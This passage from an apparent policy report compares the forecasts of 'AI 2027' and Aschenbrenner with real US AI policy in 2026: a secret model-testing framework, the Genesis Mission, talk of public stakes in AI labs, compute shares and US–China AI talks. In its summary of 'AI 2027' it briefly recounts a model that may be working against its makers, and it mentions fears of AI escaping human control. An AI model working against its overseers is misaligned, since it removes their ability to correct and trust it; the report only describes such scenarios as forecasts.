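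The order gives Commerce, CAISI's parent department, only a consulting role and puts the NSA in charge of much of the work. The NSA is better placed to judge models' hacking abilities, and it can keep the tests secret so that labs don't train for them. However, it also breaks into foreign networks and may want to use the abilities it is assessing. This resembles *AI 2027*, where the Defense Department sees Agent-2 as an advantage in cyberwarfare.

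Officials finished the framework by the August deadline after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended the meetings. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Excluding open models leaves a large gap in coverage, because they were only about four to six months behind closed ones in early 2026.

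The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes harm. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a breach at Hugging Face as evidence of this gap.

### When notice was compulsory

The June order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or government clearance of models (Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Federal policy was stricter under President Biden, whose October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to require developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

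Some states have since made notice compulsory. A California law in force since January 2026 applies to models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. New York has passed its own law on frontier models. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

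California can demand information about models that a lab has not released, while the federal government relies on labs to volunteer it. California's law doesn't require labs to let officials test those models. The federal government probably learns more about the models' hacking ability from voluntary access than California does from written summaries, but it could lose that access if a lab stopped cooperating.

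### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's main role in federal AI policy is to apply AI to science. Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the department to connect the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories in a single platform. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific AI models and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

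The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. It had 270 days, or until August 2026, to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The mission gives the government more computing power, but not enough to compete with the leading AI labs. Solstice, the largest machine planned for the national laboratories, would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne. That is equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, roughly a seventh of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The department also has to share its supercomputers among many kinds of research. It therefore still needs private labs for frontier models.

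This dependence made the department vulnerable to the dispute over Claude. After Trump's ban, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, paused work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Anthropic had joined the Genesis Mission barely two months earlier.

### Early on access, slow on security

| Step in *AI 2027* | Predicted date | Closest real event | Verdict |
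|---|---|---|---|
| Direct defense contracts grow | Late 2026 | Agreements with four labs by July 2025 | Held |
| Officials see an unreleased model | February 2027 | Mythos briefings by April 2026 | Not yet due, but already matched |
| Defense contract gains extra security terms | February 2027 | None known | Not yet due |
| Military and intelligence staff join the lab's security team | After the theft in February 2027 | None known | Not yet due |

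The briefings may have come early because a dangerous ability appeared sooner than *AI 2027* assumed, so they don't show that Washington responds to AI faster than the scenario predicted. AI progress overall ran behind the scenario, but Mythos was good enough at hacking in early 2026 to worry officials right away. In *AI 2027*, a model with comparable appeal to the military arrives in January 2027, and OpenBrain presents it to the government a month later.

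The government's involvement in the labs' security is further behind. Anthropic's facility clearance and its certification for government cloud systems protect the government's information but don't oblige the company to protect its model weights or algorithmic secrets from Chinese spies. The June order attaches conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk to early access, but labs can stay out of the framework.

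The labs have hired former intelligence officers, but no lab is known to have government staff on its security team. In *AI 2027*, government staff join the security team in response to the theft of Agent-2, so their absence is what the scenario would predict if no such theft has come to light. The missing contract terms are a clearer departure from the scenario, because the fictional President adds them before the theft, after seeing what the model can do. Real officials have known what Mythos can do since April. In its contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon spent months trying to remove limits on its own use of Claude, but there is no public sign that it made comparable demands about protecting Claude from theft.

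## Public ownership and a national AI project in the United States

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028, and in the same chapter he allowed for a start in late 2026. The latest of these dates is two years away, so the prediction is *not yet due*. Washington spent much of 2026 discussing whether to own part of the leading AI companies, but owning shares is very different from the command over research he had in mind.

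### Why he expected The Project

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with the military stakes. He thinks superintelligence will probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. Officials who believed this would treat AI like nuclear weapons and would not leave it to a startup.

He also doubts that any private company could keep out Chinese intelligence agencies once stealing model weights became their top priority. Adequate security would require constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection of data centers, much of which only a government can provide. He considers security alone almost a sufficient reason for The Project.

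He also wants superintelligence to be under a government chain of command. Whoever directs it might have enough power to overthrow the government, and he doesn't want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to have that power. Courts, constitutional checks and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. He writes that the labs' own governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", probably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and took him back within a week. A single project could also slow down for safety, which is hard for companies that are racing each other. He admits he isn't confident the government would be competent.

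These are mostly reasons why officials should want a project. For the forecast to come true, they also have to believe that superintelligence is close, and Aschenbrenner argues by analogy with Covid that they will. In early 2020, American officials dismissed the virus until it had nearly reached them. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems, to change officials' minds in the same way around 2026 or 2027.

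Anthropic's Mythos Preview was probably the closest thing so far to such a demonstration, and the government responded with a voluntary testing framework. That counts only a little against the forecast, because he expected the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, a uranium committee achieved little for two years before the full-scale bomb project began in December 1941.

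### From defense contractor to merged lab

Aschenbrenner thought the military might employ the researchers directly, but he expected "a more suave orchestration". The labs could become defense contractors, form a joint venture with the government and the large cloud companies, or agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge.

Whatever the project's legal form, the government would be in charge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could still develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed. His precedent is Boeing, which built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

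He points out that even this would be unusually private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. American companies help make nuclear weapon components, but the government never lets them possess an assembled weapon.

### Nationalization postponed in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the cabinet discusses nationalization in February 2027, after OpenBrain has shown officials its unreleased Agent-2. A staffer gives the President a memo with options from business as usual to a full takeover. His advisers from the technology industry argue that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he only adds stricter security terms to OpenBrain's defense contract.

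By August, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research, and the White House has a more drastic contingency plan. If China threatened the American lead, the government could use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. By the lag formula, with *g* = 1, that increase is equivalent to a lag of almost five months.

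In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers. The government responds by creating an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to manage OpenBrain. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest.

The two forecasts are therefore more similar than they first appear. In *AI 2027*, the President rejects nationalization, but within eight months the government is helping to run the leading lab without having bought any shares. A committee with real power over research would satisfy the looser versions of The Project, and October 2027 is within the period Aschenbrenner predicted.

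### Calls for a Manhattan Project

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI the first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects its highest priority rating, which lets them get scarce supplies first. The proposal's structure is close to the defense-contractor version of The Project.

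The commission offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI, and two years later Beijing still had not merged its labs. Critics also doubted that a crash program would work as intended. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would not wait for the United States to gain a decisive weapon. A giant computing complex is hard to hide, so China could detect it and sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with missiles.

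Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), worried more about concentrated power at home. A single project would have no domestic rivals to check it, and whoever controlled it could gain enormous influence over everyone else. Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command reaches the opposite conclusion, because he trusts existing institutions to restrain the government, while Hadshar and Davidson want several independent developers to remain as well. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives their view some support, since a lab inside a government project could hardly have refused the Pentagon's terms and gone to court.

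*America's Superintelligence Project*, the 2025 report that said China had penetrated the US AI labs, is mostly about whether a national AI project could be secured. It describes an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data center for at least six months. It also warns that many data center components come from China. If the report is right, pooling the country's best research in one project before fixing its security would make spying easier for China, because its spies would have one target to penetrate instead of several.

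The need for funding is also a weaker reason for a public project than it was in the 1940s. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or a little over $30 billion in today's money. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of GDP. The government could add mainly security, legal authority and the power to make competitors cooperate.

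### What Washington has set up

Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission only applies AI to science, and its budget is small by comparison. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports commitments of just over $5 billion across 278 projects, averaging about $18 million each. OpenAI has committed to spending about ten times that total on compute in 2026.

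In October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, including the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority, though with leaders like these it might look like the beginning of The Project. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that will reach out to consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. At this stage it resembles the uranium committee of 1939 more than the bomb project of 1941. Most advisory bodies don't lead to something much bigger, although that committee eventually did.

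### Shares for the public

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) links the statement to growing unease about AI among Trump's voters. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, had made a similar case for partial public ownership a few days earlier.

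Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic did not take part. Trump presented the idea as a way of sharing the gains from AI, and he wanted a government stake to make the American people rich, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026).

In July, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Moon (2026) explains in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman's idea was for each leading AI company to give a 5% stake to American sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of the state.

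A 5% stake in an AI company is worth $50 billion, or about $150 per American, for each trillion dollars of the company's value. Several such stakes could become a useful public asset if AI companies grow as much as their investors hope, but they would be unlikely to make individual Americans rich.

Trump returned to the subject on September 28 in an interview with TIME (2026). He said he would not nationalize the frontier labs, but when asked why the government did not take shares instead, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in the company. Neither the government nor any of the labs had announced a deal by early December.

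Trump also told the magazine that regulation could put AI companies out of business. In *AI 2027*, the President decides not to nationalize OpenBrain for much the same reason. Trump's remark fits the scenario well so far, although the fictional President decides after seeing a far more capable model.

### What a small shareholder can't do

The closest precedent is Intel, in which the government took a stake of roughly 10% in August 2025 by converting about $8.9 billion of grants into shares. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Trump told TIME that the stake had made the government about $60 billion, but even if that figure is right, the shares don't let officials decide what Intel makes.

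A 5% stake in OpenAI on similar terms would give the government any dividends and a gain if the shares rose. It would not let officials choose which models OpenAI trains, delay a release, inspect model weights or move researchers to a secure site. Other shareholders could outvote the government even on matters put to a shareholder vote.

But a larger stake doesn't necessarily give the government more control. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the U.S. government received a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. That share gives the government more say over U.S. Steel than its 10% stake gives it over Intel. A golden share in OpenAI that let the government veto decisions about security or model releases would be a real step toward The Project, though it might earn the public no money.

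Ordinary stakes could even make The Project less likely. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the concern that a government that profits when AI shares rise has a reason to regulate AI companies less strictly. It would also have a reason to keep them selling to the public, because merging the labs into a defense project that stopped selling its best models would destroy much of the value of the government's shares.

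### How evenly American compute is divided

The scenarios make a government takeover look simpler than it would be, partly because OpenBrain is so far ahead. Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five largest American developers were using for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
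| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind in compute is well within the margin of error, so nobody outside the companies can be sure which had more. OpenAI used a little under 9% of the world's compute, while OpenBrain has 20% in August 2027. Dean forecast for the scenario that the largest two or three developers would have 15% to 20% each, so even in the scenario OpenBrain was not expected to have far more compute than its largest rivals.

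OpenAI, the real-world leader, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the $40 billion *AI 2027* gives its fictional leader, OpenBrain, for the same year. Unlike in the scenario, OpenAI's rivals have grown with it.

Capital spending is also divided fairly evenly. In October, Fortune put planned spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Amazon accounts for about 30% of the four companies' combined total. These figures include some non-AI spending.

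The companies that use AI chips often rent them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, although both compete with its own AI lab. A government that took over OpenAI would therefore get its staff and models but few of the chips it uses. The government would also need the cloud companies, which is presumably why Aschenbrenner included them in the joint venture he describes.

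### A close race or one OpenBrain

Pooling compute would bring larger gains in the real United States than in the scenario. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. By the lag formula, that is equivalent to about six and a half months, compared with almost five for the transfer to OpenBrain. But merging five companies would be very disruptive, which could easily cancel some of that gain.

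Pooling chips would also be much harder to justify to the companies that lost them. In the scenario, the government can take the trailing companies' chips without shutting down research of similar quality. The top American labs were nearly level in 2025, so choosing one as the national champion would mean taking data centers from companies whose models were about as good, and those companies would sue. A joint venture would avoid choosing one company but would require competitors to share their most valuable secrets.

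The close race strengthens Aschenbrenner's safety argument. A lab with such a short lead can't pause to check a worrying model unless its rivals stop too, so someone has to coordinate the pause. A government project could do that, but so could binding rules or an agreement among the labs.

Compute may become more concentrated before the forecast is due. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. The AI Corner, a newsletter, reports an analyst's forecast that two labs will control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. The analyst assumes that the two labs' computing power, measured in gigawatts, triples every year while the world's doubles, so their share grows by half each year. If the labs are OpenAI and Anthropic, they started 2026 with about 15% of the world's compute together and would end 2028 with about 50%.

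OpenAI's plans imply slower growth. It expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would mean growing about 2.5-fold a year. If Anthropic grew at the same rate and the world's capacity kept doubling, the two companies would have about 29% of that capacity at the end of 2028. In either case, the United States would have two leading labs rather than one OpenBrain.

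### What would count as The Project

Aschenbrenner expected the government to be "at the helm", so a defense contract with an AI lab is clearly not enough to fulfill his prediction. Under its loosest wording, any such contract would count, and the prediction would have come true by July 2025, when the Pentagon had agreements with four labs.

A fair test is whether all of these are true by December 31, 2028:

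- The effort is meant to build AGI or superintelligence, and not just to buy finished models or apply them.
- Government officials can decide what the core team trains, who works on it and who may use the result.
- It includes the main research team of at least one leading lab, and a computing cluster comparable to the largest private ones.

Legal ownership doesn't matter for this test, because he expected the labs to stay at least partly private. His predictions of a merger of the leading labs, trillions of dollars from Congress and a secure site should each be judged separately.

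| Arrangement at the end of 2028 | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The government owns 5% or 10% of each leading lab, with no special rights | No |
| Agencies buy frontier models and test them before release | No |
| A federal program gives scientists AI tools, as the Genesis Mission does | No |
| The leading labs merge for commercial reasons | No |
| Officials help manage a leading lab's AGI research and can overrule the company | Yes |
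| Private labs build AGI together under a contract that the Pentagon directs | Yes |
| The government takes over a leading lab and continues its AGI research | Yes |

Since the September order announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a federal "Super Intelligence" program could involve almost any kind of AI, so a program's name will not help in applying the test.

The government could keep the early stages secret, as it did with the atomic bomb. But a full version of The Project would be hard to hide, for the same reasons that a merger of China's labs would be, and Congress would have to appropriate an enormous amount of money. If there is no visible sign of it by the end of 2028, the prediction will have failed, even if a small classified program is revealed later.

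## Military tension and talks between Washington and Beijing

In both scenarios, competition over AI becomes a military confrontation once governments believe that a lead of a few months could decide a war. In *AI 2027*, the tension starts in mid-2026, when members of the Chinese Communist Party discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to neutralize the West's advantage in chips. In February 2027, the President responds to the theft of OpenBrain's model by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has cut its main data center off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan to show they are serious.

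By August 2027, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". They ask the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centers as a last resort, while diplomats study an arms-control treaty. China is behind and wants a treaty, but Washington would rather extend its lead, so the overtures fail.

| Event in *AI 2027* | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
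|---|---|---|
| Party members discuss a blockade or invasion | Mid-2026 | Due, but public evidence can't settle it |
| American cyberattacks on DeepCent | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| Both sides move forces around Taiwan | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| Plans to strike data centers, failed treaty overtures | August 2027 | Not yet due |

Outsiders may struggle to recognize a real cyberattack of this kind. In January 2025, DeepSeek limited new registrations after what it called large-scale attacks, and Chinese state media traced some of them to American internet addresses. Attackers can use computers in any country, so the addresses didn't reveal who was responsible.

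Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead, and it destroyed Iraq's army in 100 hours of ground fighting. A country that expects to fall that far behind has a strong incentive to disable its rival's computing clusters before that happens. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained little. With AI, a country that secretly resumed research could gain a decisive lead within months.

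He therefore wanted a secure American lead of about two years before any deal. Under the deal, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference. He set no date for this, though he noted that 2027 was both his rough date for AGI and the year by which some analysts expected China to be ready to invade Taiwan.

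### Taiwan without a chip crisis

Chinese forces practiced blockading Taiwan in large exercises in April and December 2025. Beijing presented them as warnings to Taiwan's government and its foreign supporters. The December exercise came less than two weeks after Washington approved about $11 billion of arms sales to the island. Neither exercise had a known link to AI chips. In November 2026, Croucher wrote in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Chinese jets were still practicing for an invasion.

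A blockade would also be a slow way for China to catch up. The rest of the world has about 6.1 times China's compute, according to ChinaTalk's figures. If a blockade stopped every delivery from Taiwan and the only new chips came from Huawei at its estimated 2026 rate, the ratio would still be about 4.7 a year later. China would suffer too, since foreign chips, nearly all made by TSMC, supply about two-thirds of its compute. A longer blockade would hurt the United States more, because its advantage depends on a steady supply of new chips.

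Trump has treated Taiwan partly as a subject for negotiation. He said arms sales to the island could be "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and in September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). The White House's summary of the May summit in Beijing did not mention Taiwan, which reportedly featured prominently in the private talks (The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*). China says Trump told Xi in November that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. American officials have used that wording for decades, so it was not a new concession.

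### Magnets for chips

The two governments have fought mainly with trade restrictions. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many other products. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of them, and car factories abroad soon ran short of magnets. Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May and lifted the restriction in July, after China agreed to issue the licenses faster. Lutnick said that allowing H20 sales again was part of the same deal.

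The next round involved AI more directly. In late September 2025, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later, China claimed the right to license foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths, much as Washington claims jurisdiction over chips made in Taiwan. The Chinese rules called for case-by-case review of advanced chips and AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of October he met Xi in South Korea, and each side suspended its new rules for a year.

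At the May 2026 summit, China promised to address American concerns about rare earth shortages, but the two countries reached no specific agreement on rare earths, according to Financial News (2026). The wider trade truce now runs until January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Washington's willingness to trade chips for magnets suggests it was not convinced that chips would decide the next war, though it also had a military reason to make the deal, because missiles and fighter jets need magnets. Washington does limit what it will trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent kept chip controls out of the AI talks that preceded the September summit (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). In November, Commerce filed its rule on rented chips three days before Trump met Xi, and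 the two met anyway. Bessent said afterward that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, after Trump had taken a "very firm line" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI under President Biden, at talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

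In May, Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. Fudan University (2026) credits the meeting with helping to bring AI into a more practical framework for dialogue. Both sides spoke of "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

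Days before the September summit in Washington, Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such alerts and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But China's text calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American term is the administration's new label for AI and does not mean that either government expects superintelligence.

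Some have compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said publicly which incidents would justify an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The channel would also be useful only if both sides answered it, and China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

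Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties doesn't rule out a channel like this. Neither country gives up any research by agreeing to send warnings, so neither can get ahead by breaking the promise. The channel is therefore easier to agree on than a limit on AI development, but it does less to slow a race.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met there for an hour on November 19. It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue session that both governments had promised for November.

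### What the leaders agreed about military AI

Bessent announced the main result the next day on CNBC. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described a narrower promise that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement.

The broad version could forbid a drone from choosing its own target, while the narrow one would allow it if a person had ordered the larger operation. The broad version would also be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's refusal earlier in the year to accept Anthropic's contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

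China's published account mentions no such agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This general aim is compatible with Bessent's account but does not specifically cover weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" without saying what they are. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the military promise would work.

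A promise to keep humans in control of weapons would be difficult to verify, because a software update could remove the human from a weapon's decisions without changing anything an inspector can see from outside. Both governments have their own reasons to stay in control of their forces, so the promise is easier to honor but may change little.

A treaty limiting AI still looks a long way off. Nuclear weapons are easier to count than AI systems, yet the same day's talks on them achieved no more than those on AI. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and made no commitments to cut their arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

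### What Trump and Xi say about rules

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi again asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed its definition, according to BigGo Finance. In September, Trump had said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and described the Justice Department as the main guardrail (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

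Xi's request came three days after *Qiushi* warned that AI might escape human control. The request may reflect real concern, but China also has a strategic reason to make it, because the country that is behind loses less from limits on the most advanced AI. The fictional China of *AI 2027* wants a treaty for the same reason.

Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on November 9. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the Call contains no deadlines or common risk limits. Even a stricter agreement would not restrain the two governments in the race the scenarios describe unless they signed it.

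### Arms race or trade rivalry?

In an arms race, each state builds up its forces mainly because it fears the other's. Some American policy fits this description. According to Berkowitz, Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI. Bessent called an American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The friendly summits also took place amid considerable hostility. Before the May meeting, Washington sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite imagery that helped Iran strike American forces, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

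A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation argues that neither the White House nor the Politburo believes in superintelligence the way the heads of AI companies do. It compares the belief that China wants superintelligence to the domino theory, the fear of spreading communism that helped draw the United States into the Vietnam War. Beijing's preference for practical uses of AI supports this view. Some Chinese commentators see a contest for influence and say Washington sought AI talks because it feared losing its lead after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026).

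Trade between the two countries doesn't settle whether they are in an arms race over AI, because Britain and Germany traded heavily during their naval race before 1914. But Britain didn't sell Germany battleships, while Washington has licensed sales to China of chips that can train advanced AI. It is hard to imagine a government doing that if it expected a few months' lead in AI to decide a war. Beijing has refused most of those chips, which suggests that it doesn't expect this either. Most of the money for American AI also comes from companies competing for customers, and they would probably spend much of it even if China had no AI labs.

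The two countries therefore have an intense commercial and technological rivalry with some military aspects, but not yet the arms race that the scenarios describe. This counts against *AI 2027* mainly in its account of China, whose leadership commits to the race in mid-2026. The scenario's US administration ranks AI only fifth among its priorities until February 2027, and the mood in Washington doesn't turn grim until August, when AI does most AI research. Officials who bargain over chips today could think very differently if AI reached that point.

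The current calm also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that as long as they were both in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". They were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when the trade truce would have less than a month left.
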